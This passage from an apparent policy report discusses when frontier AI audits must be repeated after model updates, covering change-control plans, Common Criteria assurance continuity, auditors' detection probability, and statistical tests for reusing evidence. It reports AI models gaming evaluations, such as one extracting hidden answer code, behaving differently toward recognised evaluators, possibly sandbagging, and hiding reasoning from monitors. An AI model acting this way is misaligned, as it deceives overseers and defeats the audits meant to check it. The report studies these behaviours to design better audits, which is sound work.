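The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes its two main parts, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to its model and explains how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in real use.

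An AI developer could write a plan like this for its hacking filter. The developer might commit to retraining the filter every month and releasing each version only after 299 independent attempts to get past it had failed, which would be evidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. The auditor would approve the plan once and then check that the developer was following it. This seems to suit routine updates to filters and prompts. It is much less suitable for a new base model, because the developer can't list in advance the abilities that will emerge from training. A plan for one product can also be too narrow. In CERRE's hospital example, the vendor recalibrated the risk score under an approved plan, and the problem appeared in another company's system.

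The EU approach has a more basic problem with frontier models. CERRE points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare an updated version with. Its purpose is also hard to define. If a developer adds planning and tools to a chat system, it might start to rank job applicants as one step in a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for recruitment. An audit report could supply a baseline if it recorded the exact version, configuration and uses that the auditors examined.

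Common Criteria has a baseline, and its rules assume that products will change. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), published by CCDB, the board that maintains the standard, sets out the process. The developer analyses the effect of each change and sends a report to the certification body, which decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the existing certificate also covers the new version. A major change requires independent evaluators to examine the product again, though they can reuse results that still apply.

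CCDB classifies a change as major or minor by its effect on assurance rather than its size. A tiny edit can be major if it undermines the evidence for a product's security, and extensive changes can be minor if they leave that evidence intact. A bug fix can be either. CCDB says there is "no fixed method" for telling major changes from minor ones and offers examples instead. Changing a claim about security requirements is major, for instance, while changing the product's name is minor.

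Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's Common Criteria scheme, therefore tells developers to compare each new version with both the originally certified version and the previous one. AI audits need the same safeguard. Five updates that each raise a model's score by 15% will together double it (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), using up half of a two-doubling margin even if each new version seems harmless when compared only with the previous one.

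The scheme also generally limits minor changes to the first two years after certification. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* adds that approval of a minor change doesn't postpone the certificate's expiry date, so a developer can't use small updates to put off a full evaluation forever.

This process works only if the certification body can trust the developer's analysis, and CCDB lists an appropriate level of trust among its assumptions. That assumption is also reasonable for AAL-1 and AAL-2, where auditors expect mistakes more than fraud. It isn't reasonable at AAL-3 and AAL-4, because a developer that might hide a training run might also describe a major change as a minor one. Auditors at those levels would have to find and assess the changes themselves.

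### Permitted updates that catch users out

An update can pass every one of these tests and still invalidate an audit finding. People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, and the update may make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley call part of this problem update opacity, a term Hatherley introduced earlier. It arises when expert users can't explain why the current version responds differently from the previous one to the same input.

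One example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. After eight months of use, new firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the vendor retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall accuracy improves a little, and the update stays within what the original assessment allowed. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and some borderline cases get a different recommendation than before.

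In one version of the story, a doctor who still doesn't know about the change four days later follows a recommendation to wait, and the patient gets worse. The vendor can show that the system was still compliant, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding when to tell users about such an update. The vendor chooses several measures of how the system works and records them when the system first goes into use. After each update it measures them again and calculates how far they have moved. It then notifies users if

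distance(measures at first use, measures now) > ε

where ε is a threshold set lower than the change that would require a new assessment. In the simplest version, the distance is the sum of the differences. With invented figures, accuracy might rise from 0.93 to 0.94 while the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 0.20 to 0.29. The distance is then 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If ε were 0.05, the vendor would have to notify the doctors, even though the system had become more accurate.

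Whether an update triggers a notice depends heavily on which measures the vendor tracks. If the vendor had tracked only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and the doctors would not have been notified. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that measures and thresholds have to be chosen case by case, and they leave it to future work to test whether such notices help. Like IPA's comparison with the original version, their fixed baseline keeps small changes from accumulating unnoticed. But once the system has moved beyond the threshold, every later update triggers a notice, however small, unless the vendor resets the baseline. Doctors who get notices every month may stop reading them.

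For an auditor, the example matters most for findings about human oversight. A finding that staff catch most of the system's mistakes depends on what they have learned about a particular version. After this update, the auditor would need to check that finding again, even though the model did better in its own tests.

### Incidents and new attacks

Another rule is to repeat the audit after a serious failure or misuse. Incidents reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and few people would defend an old finding after a real attack had contradicted it. The weakness of this rule is that someone may already have been harmed by then.

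A period without incidents is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that a clean record may be due to light use, cautious operators, poor reporting or chance. A product with a 2% chance of a serious incident each month has about a 78% chance of going a year without one (0.98¹²). The survey recommends recording near misses too, including unexpected stops, repeated retries and times a person had to correct the system. AI developers could also record misuse attempts that a filter only just stopped.

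The product may also become less safe because attackers have improved. Common Criteria treats this separately from changes to the product. CCDB warns that extending a certificate to a slightly changed version gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. To provide that assurance, evaluators carry out a "re-assessment", in which they update their analysis of the product's weaknesses and, where necessary, try to break in again. They don't repeat most of the other evaluation work.

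Re-assessment would suit AI audits well, since people keep finding new ways past a model's filters even when the model stays the same. Its weakness is that under the CCDB's process the developer or another sponsor normally requests it, and a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to do so. An AI scheme could let the auditor start a re-assessment whenever somebody publishes an attack that worked on similar products.

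### Five changes to one audited system

An invented example makes it easier to compare the rules on the same product. In March, auditors tested a model with its filter off and found that the longest hacking tasks it could complete half the time were ones that take an expert two hours. The danger threshold was eight hours. The auditors also found that the filter stopped nearly all requests for help with hacking.

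Under the compute rule, a new audit is due when a model has four times the compute of the old one. Under the capability rule, it is due when the score reaches four hours, which is halfway through the margin, measured in doublings. Under the configuration rule, it is due when the developer changes the model, prompt, filters or tools. Each row of the table describes a separate change that might happen in May.

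| Change in May | Compute rule | Capability rule | Configuration rule | What auditors should test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer relaxes the filter | No | No | Yes | The filter |
| The developer adds memory and a tool that runs code | No | Only if the test includes them | Yes | Capability with both, and the filter over several sessions |
| The developer trains the model on programming, using 1% more compute, and the score rises to five hours | No | Yes | Yes | Capability, refusals and sandbagging |
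| A successor with five times the compute scores three hours | Yes | No | Yes | Almost everything about the model |
| Outsiders publish a new way past the filter | No | No | No | The filter |

A six-month calendar rule would not require an audit until September in any of these cases, and an incident rule would require one only after somebody had misused the product. The configuration rule works best, but it would require an audit even if the developer only corrected a comma in the system prompt, and it would not require one for the new attack.

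The successor is the hardest case. A score of three hours is more than one doubling below the threshold, so the developer could argue that the March finding still holds. But the March auditors tested different weights, and the new score is little evidence of whether the successor refuses as reliably as the old model or underperforms on purpose during tests. Someone would at least have to compare the two models in detail before relying on the old evidence.

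The configuration rule should probably trigger a quick check rather than a full audit. The developer would log every change, and the auditor would assess which findings it could affect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends something similar for robots. A minor change might need only a few targeted tests, while one that alters the robot's core behaviour or gives it more physical power may need a new evaluation. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to more physical power would be a tool that runs code or moves money. The capability margin would then help determine how urgent the tests were, and a calendar limit would catch anything missing from the log.

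### No agreed meaning of "material change"

Someone still has to decide which changes in the log are material. Brundage and colleagues note that accountants have established thresholds for materiality, but acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts as a material change for frontier AI, including how large a change in capability must be. They want every certificate to define material changes and state the conditions it depends on, and they mention automatically downgrading it when a condition fails.

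A single percentage for all models wouldn't work well. A 10% rise in a model's score hardly matters when the score is far below a threshold, but it matters a great deal when the score is just under one, and it may have no bearing on a finding about the security of the weights. It makes more sense to define materiality separately for each finding, before the audit ends. The March report could have stated that its finding on cyberattacks would lapse if the score reached four hours or the model gained a tool that runs code, and that its finding on the filter would lapse if anyone published a successful new attack.

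If these definitions are left to each report, however, two reports at the same level could expire under very different conditions, and a buyer who saw only the level wouldn't know. The developer also has an interest in a high bar for requiring a new audit, and at AAL-1 and AAL-2 it may be choosing and paying the auditor.

Shared guidance would make that harder. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, with numerical thresholds where they are practical, and points to European guidance on software in medical devices, which has worked examples and a decision flowchart. It accepts that difficult cases will still need individual judgement. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. They will concern high-risk systems, whose rules don't apply until late 2027 or 2028. A general-purpose model that no one has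 assessed for a particular purpose will still have no baseline for measuring changes.

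## Why the same tests can give less assurance for a newer model

Suppose the auditor in the running example tests the March model and its May successor in the same way, for three weeks each, and finds nothing alarming in either. Both audits meet the written criteria for AAL-1. But if the successor's hacking ability is harder to bring out, its clean result is weaker evidence, and readers can't tell that from the AAL-1 label.

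What has changed is the audit's detection probability, *d*. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone tests the model, that it has a serious problem. If the auditors find nothing, and assuming they never raise false alarms, the chance that a problem remains is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Two audit teams could follow the same written procedure and still have different values of *d*, which changes how often their clean reports are wrong. As an illustration, suppose 200 out of 1,000 models have a serious problem, so *p* is 0.2. A team with a *d* of 0.9 finds 180 of them and misses 20. It also gives clean reports to the 800 harmless models, so 20 of its 820 clean reports are wrong, or 2.4%. A team with a *d* of 0.5 misses 100 of the 200, so 100 of its 900 clean reports are wrong, or 11.1%.

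The prior chance of a problem, *p*, also matters. If more capable models are more likely to have a dangerous ability, and *p* rises to 0.4, a clean audit leaves a 6.3% chance of a problem when *d* is 0.9 and a 25% chance when *d* is 0.5. A clean audit of a successor could therefore deserve less confidence even if the auditors were as good at finding problems as before.

The evidence that *d* can fall is mostly indirect. It comes from tests that newer models find too easy or have learned to get round, and from models behaving differently when they recognise the tester.

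### Tests that run out of range

METR's time horizon, the measure behind the doubling time in the previous section, shows how a good test can give less assurance for newer models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

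The method needs tasks that the model fails. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability stopped. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In a January note, METR (2026) had said that its error bars were historically about a factor of two each way. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

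Even when a model completes nearly every task in a test suite, the auditor can still tell that it has crossed a danger threshold within the suite's range, such as eight hours. But if the threshold is 40 hours and lies above that range, the suite can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one. An auditor could honestly report "no evidence" that either model had crossed the threshold, in the style of the AAL-1 sample finding, and be wrong about the 60-hour model. It would be better to report that the test couldn't settle the question.

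According to The Decoder, METR said that at these levels its old suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, though not precisely enough for numerical comparisons.

Test designers can also extend the range. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update came 196 days after the May warning. At the previous section's two faster doubling times, about four months and 89 days, the best models' time horizon would have grown by a factor of roughly 3 to 4.6 while auditors waited for it.

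The open-ended tasks also need human judgement. In one, METR's researchers had to score evaluations that models had designed. Human scoring extends the test to work that a computer can't mark, but two auditors are probably less likely to give the same score.

Measurements within the range can be rough as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum author's reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different ways of handling the uncertainty in human completion times. Individual time horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend may therefore be good enough for planning when to audit, but a model measured at four hours could have a true time horizon anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours, so it might be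 below or above an eight-hour threshold.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran its test suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

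| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. An audit criterion that specified the tasks and the number of runs, but not how to treat cheating, would have allowed all three numbers.

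How an auditor should score cheating depends on the claim being tested. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as set. But if the claim is that the model can't help with a novel cyberattack, a successful exploit of the test environment is some evidence against that claim, and recording it only as a failed task would discard that evidence.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended more on OpenAI's own evidence than it would have if METR's test had worked, so METR had to take more on trust, in the terms of the AALs.

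METR also explained why finding less misbehaviour wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In the formula, auditors may find fewer problems because *p* has fallen or because *d* has, and they can't tell which from the number of problems alone. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't resolve this, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

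### Models that respond to who is asking

An audit also becomes less informative if the model treats the auditor differently from other people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested for this in a study that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published in August 2026. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address into the text the model reads, and changed the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same.

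The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary members of the US public

In three of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, and respond to borderline harmful requests. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to grade answers.

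The average effects were small but statistically clear. With well-known people in AI, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. On average, it was no less likely to refuse borderline requests.

Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Invented colleagues of well-known people in AI shifted the model's confidence and grades in the same direction as the real people did, but by less. So an evaluator's work email might affect a test even if the model has no knowledge of the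 evaluator.

Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity and four controls. Confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The shifts didn't grow steadily in newer models, so this part of the study isn't evidence that *d* is falling.

The models' written reasoning provides better evidence. Among the earlier models, GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. In the latest GPT and Claude models the figure was below 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. An auditor who followed a fixed rule to check the reasoning for signs that the model recognised the user would have found many in some older models and almost none in the newest GPT and Claude models. This does not show that those models had stopped noticing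 who was asking, because their behaviour still shifted. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) also reports that that model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether models hide dangerous abilities from auditors, and they say the behaviour they saw isn't obviously harmful so far. They worry that it could be a precursor to sandbagging, and that tests full of made-up names and companies may miss behaviour that only real identities bring out. An auditor can partly deal with this by running the same test under several realistic identities and comparing the results, but using five identities takes five times as many runs.

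Recognising the tester is related to recognising that a conversation is a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an older study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, which found that leading models were already surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

Old test scenarios can also make a new model look safer than it is without any such recognition. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe deliberately searching for interesting failures, and their final scenarios often included details tailored to the models they were working with. They warn that another model may fail less often partly because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. Likewise, if the March model's successor failed less often on scenarios tuned on the March model, it might be safer, or it might have slightly different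 weaknesses.

### What could raise the detection probability

Auditors' methods improve too, and a well-equipped audit of a new model could have a higher *d* than last year's audit of an old one. Auditors can get better at drawing out what a model can do, write private tests that it can't have seen in training, examine its internals, and use other models for some of the work.

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two methods each find half of all serious problems, and their failures are independent, together they find 75%. With *p* at 0.2, a clean result from both leaves a 5.9% chance of a serious problem, compared with 11.1% after a clean result from one. But if both methods depend on the model not recognising that it is being tested, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the second adds much less. Examining the model's internals might remove that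 dependence, but fresh test questions don't, because a model can recognise a new test as a test.

METR's recent 11-week examination of how fast Anthropic was improving its models shows what deeper access to a company can add. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe it had reached this threshold, then invited METR to check the claim. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in a system card for one of its models. METR put it at 1.9 times, and said its figure was higher because it included data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence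 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The assessment shows that auditors limited to public models would have missed the most recent evidence. It doesn't measure *d*, because the interval includes both figures and the assessment concerned the pace of research rather than a hidden danger in a model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so METR's confidence probably rose by more than an outsider's should have. This matters if an assurance level is supposed to describe the confidence of a sceptical third party.

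For now, automation seems more likely to help auditors search thoroughly where they already know to look. Zhong and colleagues had a small language model read the reasoning from about 14,000 trials for signs of awareness, which would have taken people months. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating before human reviewers check it. Models seem much worse at deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

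Some auditors would rather watch real use than build better tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Samples of real use could reveal whether a model behaves differently outside tests, but they are unlikely to include a rare and disastrous request, and an audit before release has no real use to sample.

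Whether *d* rises or falls probably depends on the claim. Auditors who have access to the weights, enough time and new tasks may well keep measuring a model's hacking ability accurately as it grows. It is harder to be optimistic about claims that a model has no harmful intentions, because most of the evidence is how the model behaves under observation.

### Testing auditors with planted problems

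A standards body could find out whether *d* has changed by repeating the hidden-capability trials described earlier on each generation of models. The auditors in these trials would need the same time, access and tools as in a real audit at the level in question.

Suppose a team finds 27 of 30 planted problems in this year's models and 18 of 30 in next year's, using the same methods. The best estimate of *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If *p* is still 0.2, the chance that a problem remains after a clean audit rises from 2.4% to 9.1%.

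Thirty trials give only a rough figure. The 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 30 is about 73% to 98%, so the chance that a problem remains could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.2%. More trials would narrow the range, but if each trial were a full AAL-1 audit, at an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, even thirty would cost $9 million to $18 million. A standards body would probably have to run shorter trials on parts of an audit, then argue that the results apply to the whole.

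That argument has several steps, and each could fail. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that combining two well-supported inferences doesn't always produce a well-supported conclusion. For example, auditors who found planted problems in one model during a trial might miss a problem that arose naturally in a new model, even if other research shows that the two models have similar general abilities. Planted problems might be easier to find than natural ones because someone added them in a short burst of training, or harder because someone took care to hide them.

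The trials also need the developer's help, because planting a problem in a closed model requires the ability to train it further. That help matters most for the newest models, since old results are least reliable for them. If a developer refused, auditors would have to use an older or open model and give a wider range for *d*.

Even so, poor trial results would give readers information that the current levels don't. A team that found only 10 of 30 fairly easy planted problems would have trouble defending a high assurance level, however many interviews it held.

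### What each remedy costs in comparability

When *d* falls, a standards body could put dates and versions on its levels, define each level by demonstrated detection, or require the best methods available at the time. Each option would, in its own way, make audits from different years harder to compare.

| Remedy | What the same level means in two different years | What it costs in comparability |
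|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | The same procedure, but only within one version | A new version can change the results even if the models haven't changed |
| Demonstrated detection | About the same chance of finding a problem | The planted problems have to stay similar in kind and difficulty as models change |
| Current best methods | About the same effort, judged against the field | Audits from different years may have no test in common |

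Revising a test suite can change scores substantially even when the models stay the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the measured ratio between GPT-5 and the older models grew by a factor of about 2.4 for one and 3.6 for the other. Comparing a GPT-4 score from the old suite with a GPT-5 score from the new one would mix real progress with the effect of the revised tasks.

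METR could see the effect because it ran older models on the new tasks. Whenever an audit scheme changed a procedure, it would need to do the same by testing a few fixed models under both the old and new versions. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, so testing a handful of models would be feasible. Developers would have to keep those models available, and the comparison would be less reliable for a new model that differed greatly from all of them.

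Even if the scale stays constant, readers can be misled if they treat equal ratios on it as equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that AI has hardly more difficulty with tasks that take humans 30 minutes than with tasks that take 2. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the scale fits, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. An audit report could include such a plot to help readers avoid this mistake.

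Versions are also useful only if auditors record what they did. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published AI test results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These were mostly ordinary benchmark results rather than audits, but auditors who kept records this poor wouldn't be able to tell later whether the model or the test had changed.

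Demonstrated detection is the best remedy for readers who want a level to mean the same confidence every year. It doesn't let them compare scores directly, because auditors may have used different tests to reach the same *d*. The trials also have part of the versioning problem. If the planted problems stay the same, auditors will learn to find them, and measured detection will rise even if auditors get no better at finding real problems. If the planted problems change every year, a fall in detection from 0.9 to 0.6 may only mean that this year's were harder. Reusing some of them each year would help here too.

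A rule that auditors must use the best current methods keeps them from relying on outdated tools, but it doesn't guarantee that those methods are good enough to give confidence in the result. Between METR's warning in May 2026 and its update in November, an auditor could have used the best public suite of long software tasks and still been unable to measure the strongest models well. The audit would have kept its assurance level under a best-methods rule, while a detection rule would have required the standards body to say that nobody could currently offer that level for that claim.

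Developers wouldn't like that, especially if a contract already required the level. But it is another reason for the combination suggested earlier, where detection defines the level and a dated procedure is the usual way to reach it. If the procedure falls below the required *d* and nothing better is available, the standards body should suspend the level for the claims that the procedure no longer supports. Lowering the required *d* to match what auditors can manage would keep every contract in force, but next year's AAL-2 would give less assurance than this year's.

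## Reusing evidence from an earlier release

When the May model is due for audit, the auditor who examined the March model already has a file of test tasks, scores, transcripts and interview notes. Starting again would make the developer pay twice for work that would have come out the same, but copying the March conclusions into the May report would give readers findings about a model nobody tested. Most re-audits should reuse some of the file and redo the rest, so the auditor needs a way to decide what to keep.

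### Sorting the March file

Reynolds suggests asking whether each piece of evidence is "projectible", meaning whether there is good reason to extend it from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. He describes evidence by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. For the March cyber tests, the object was one set of weights in one configuration, and the population was a set of unpublished intrusion tasks. The conditions were ten tries at each task with the filters off, the outcome was the number of tasks completed, and the period was March.

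To use that result for the successor, the auditor must match all five or show separately that any difference doesn't matter. The object and the period have both changed. The successor isn't the same object just because it shares a product name or much of its training with the earlier model, since models from one family can behave differently.

Reynolds argues that after an update, auditors need to re-examine only the parts of an argument that depend on what changed. They can often reuse task definitions, rules for choosing cases, reference answers, scoring procedures and evidence about "unchanged parts of the workflow". They need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs whenever the model has changed materially. Reynolds doesn't discuss a developer's organisational controls, but a release procedure that stays the same seems to count as an unchanged part of the workflow.

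| Evidence in the March file | Can the auditor reuse it in May? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task definitions | Usually | The tasks are now too easy, or the developer has trained on them |
| Scoring rules | Usually | The successor cheats in a way the rules don't cover |
| Design of the release procedure | Yes, if it hasn't changed | A new team reads the same procedure differently |
| Records that managers followed the procedure | No, they cover only the March release | Managers rushed the May release |
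| Security of the stored weights | Yes, if the new weights have the same protection | The developer keeps a copy somewhere else |
| How often staff catch misuse | Only in part | The successor's harmful answers are harder to spot |
| What the model can do | No | |
| Whether the model refuses or sandbags | No | |

The row on staff is the easiest to get wrong, because the staff and their instructions may not have changed. Reynolds gives a similar example, in which lawyers catch 90% of the defects in memos drafted by several AI systems. The weaker systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can check, while the stronger ones mostly leave out an important case, which a reviewer can't tell from the memo alone. The 90% average is correct, but it overstates how well the lawyers check the stronger systems. Similarly, a misuse team that caught nearly all the March model's bad answers could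 catch a smaller share of a more fluent successor's.

Missing evidence about a new release doesn't make the old finding false. In another of Reynolds's invented examples, a law firm tests an AI research tool on 200 requests of one type and finds one defective memo after review, which meets its 3% limit. The claim that a later version will also meet the limit remains "unresolved" because the firm hasn't sampled that version. An auditor could use the same label for March findings that nobody has yet checked on the successor, which would be more accurate than calling them "valid" or "expired".

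Reuse also depends on which records the auditor kept. An average score from March is of little use in May, because two models can have the same average but fail on different tasks. Reynolds wants evaluators to keep results for each item, along with the prompts, tool settings, scoring decisions and exact model version. If the developer won't say what it changed, or keeps changing the model during the audit, the auditor should give a narrower or conditional finding.

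The new tests also need the right level of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1, their black-box level, might suit a minor update to an existing model, AL2 a significant jump in capability and AL3 a step change. But nobody knows how much more capable the new model is until someone has tested it. A sensible auditor would probably start with a few of the hardest March tasks and ask for deeper access if the successor did much better on them.

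### Updating a safety case with each release

A developer that has written a safety case for the March model can adapt it for the successor. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide a template for this, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports that claim in four ways:

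- It shows that a formal change-control procedure governed the update, including a way to return to the old version.
- It compares the new version with the previous one, or with another system, and finds "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks.
- It tracks safety indicators over time and shows that they stay within limits it declared beforehand.
- It keeps records showing that someone checked and approved the revised safety case.

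In the running example, the developer could reuse most of the first item, because the change-control procedure doesn't depend on the weights. It would have to produce the comparison and the approval records again. The indicators, which might include the share of conversations the misuse team flags each week, would show very little about the successor on its first day, since almost all the data would come from the March model. Every item in the case needs a date and a link to the version it describes, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a new one.

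The pattern is harder to follow for a company that builds its product on another developer's model. Lee and colleagues point out that the model may change outside the company's control or even without its knowledge. If the company doesn't know about a change, it can't compare the new version with the old one.

They are also cautious about arguing from similarity. A hospital tool that gets a new interface but keeps the same model and safety features is a fairly good candidate for such an argument, but the argument weakens as systems diverge in architecture or context. A successor that can run code differs from the March model in a way that matters a great deal for cyberattacks.

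The weakest part of the pattern is its test for degradation. A large difference may not be statistically significant if the sample is small. If the March model complies with 2 of 200 harmful requests and its successor with 6 of 200, the successor's rate is three times as high, but the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. A developer that tested fewer requests would therefore find it easier to pass.

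### Is the new release worse by more than the agreed margin?

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. Medical researchers use it to check that a new drug isn't worse than an existing one by more than a margin they fix in advance. They assume the drug is worse by more than that margin unless the trial rules it out, so a small trial makes the test harder to pass.

Suppose the auditor sends each model 2,000 harmful requests. The March model complies with 20, or 1.0%, and the successor with 26, or 1.3%. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, but some of it could be chance. The auditor therefore calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound, the largest difference that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

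upper bound = (p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here *p*₁ is the old model's rate, *p*₂ is the new model's rate and *n* is the number of requests sent to each. The square root is about 0.34 points, so the upper bound is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.34, or about 0.85 points. The new model passes if the agreed margin is 1 point and fails if it is 0.5 points.

Failing only means the test can't rule out that the successor is more than 0.5 points worse. With the same two rates, the auditor would need about 15,400 requests per model to bring the upper bound down to 0.5. With 2,000 requests per model, even a successor exactly as safe as the March model would fail the 0.5-point margin about half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 4,900.

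The earlier comparison, between 2 of 200 and 6 of 200, now gives the right answer. The upper bound on the difference is about 4.3 percentage points, far above either margin, so the successor fails.

Someone has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and that choice matters more than the arithmetic. If the old rate is 1%, a margin of 1 percentage point allows the new rate to double. If users sent a million harmful requests a month, the successor could answer 10,000 more of them and still be within the margin. Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how generous a margin can be. They tested an AI system as a replacement for one of two human reviewers in a process for judging government tenders. The reviewers' inconsistency fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.8%, and the acceptance threshold was 5%. If that threshold were a margin for the difference, it would have allowed inconsistency to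 rise to 8%. Their write-up also gives the difference as −0.2% in one place and mistakenly as 2.8%, the new rate, in another.

The auditor can compare the models more precisely with the same number of requests by sending identical ones to both. Suppose both models comply with 15 of them, the March model alone with another 5, and the successor alone with another 11. The difference is still 0.3 points, but the upper bound falls to about 0.63 points because much of the random variation is now common to both models' results and cancels out when they are compared. The successor still fails the 0.5-point margin, but by less.

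Matching the requests also reveals changes that the average hides. Here, the successor's result differed on 16 requests. If the two models had no failures in common, it would differ on 46, and the difference between their averages would still be 0.3 points. Reynolds cites an experiment in which other researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in scores was under one percentage point, while individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. The comparisons shared questions and used related models, so they aren't 32 independent results, but they show that individual results can change a lot while the average stays steady.

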